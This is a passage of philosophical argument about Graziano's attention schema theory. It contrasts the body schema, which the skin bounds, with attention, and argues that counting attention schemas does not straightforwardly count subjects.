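The skin gives the body a boundary that we can find without asking what controls the body. Anyone can see that a woman's arm is still part of her body after a stroke paralyses it. De Vignemont and colleagues contrast the skin with the boundaries between body parts, such as the wrist and the hand, which depend partly on how people choose to divide the body. The body schema can extend past the skin. According to Graziano and Webb, women who wore feathered hats came to duck low enough to save the feathers, but the hats did not become part of their bodies.

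Attention has nothing that obviously corresponds to skin. Graziano and Webb say it has no very precise location and is only vaguely inside the head. An experimenter could still partly map attention, without identifying a controller, by strengthening one signal and recording which others weaken. But this would reveal small competitions inside larger ones, and signals can compete for the same processing without belonging to the same subject, as with the two simulated people on one server.

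This could make the pair rule circular. To count pairs, we need to know which attention each schema describes, and the earlier answer relied on the loop that connects the schema, the controller and attention. We can identify an arm before asking which model and controller go with it, but we may have to use the controller to decide what counts as one attention, and then use that attention to decide which controller belongs to the pair. The case of Beth and Ann suggested identifying a person's attention instead by whose judgments the winning signals reach. That avoids using the controller, but it assumes we already know which judgments belong to whom.

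The body also provides an independent check on the model. A volunteer who feels that she has two bodies is wrong, because there is only one on the bed. When we count systems that attribute awareness to themselves, we can check whether the attribution comes from a description of attention, but there is no further object, like the body, to count and compare with the result.

Even a perfect count of body schemas would not be a count of subjects, and nobody in this literature offers it as one. If the working and protective schemas turned out to be entirely separate, an ordinary adult would have two body schemas but still be one subject. If IW turned out to have no body schema, he would still be one subject too. The twins have two body schemas and are plainly two people, but we knew they were two people before we counted their schemas.

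To count subjects by counting attention schemas, we need a reason why attention schemas should matter in a way that body schemas do not. In Graziano's theory, the reason is that an attention schema contains the information behind the judgment "I am aware", whereas a body schema contains only the information behind claims such as "my arm is raised". But this reason concerns the judgment a schema supports. Both kinds of schema help a controller, so helping a controller cannot explain why we should count subjects by attention schemas rather than by body schemas.

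In the vibration experiment, the estimate of the arm that guided pointing differed from the estimate that people felt. If attention is like the body in this way, the model that helps to steer attention may not be the model that informs the judgment of awareness. The controller and the model it uses would then form a pair without the information needed for a claim to be aware, and the model with that information would belong to no pair. The evidence about bodies gives some reason to doubt Graziano's assumption that one model does both jobs, although the analogy with the body makes that assumption easy to understand.
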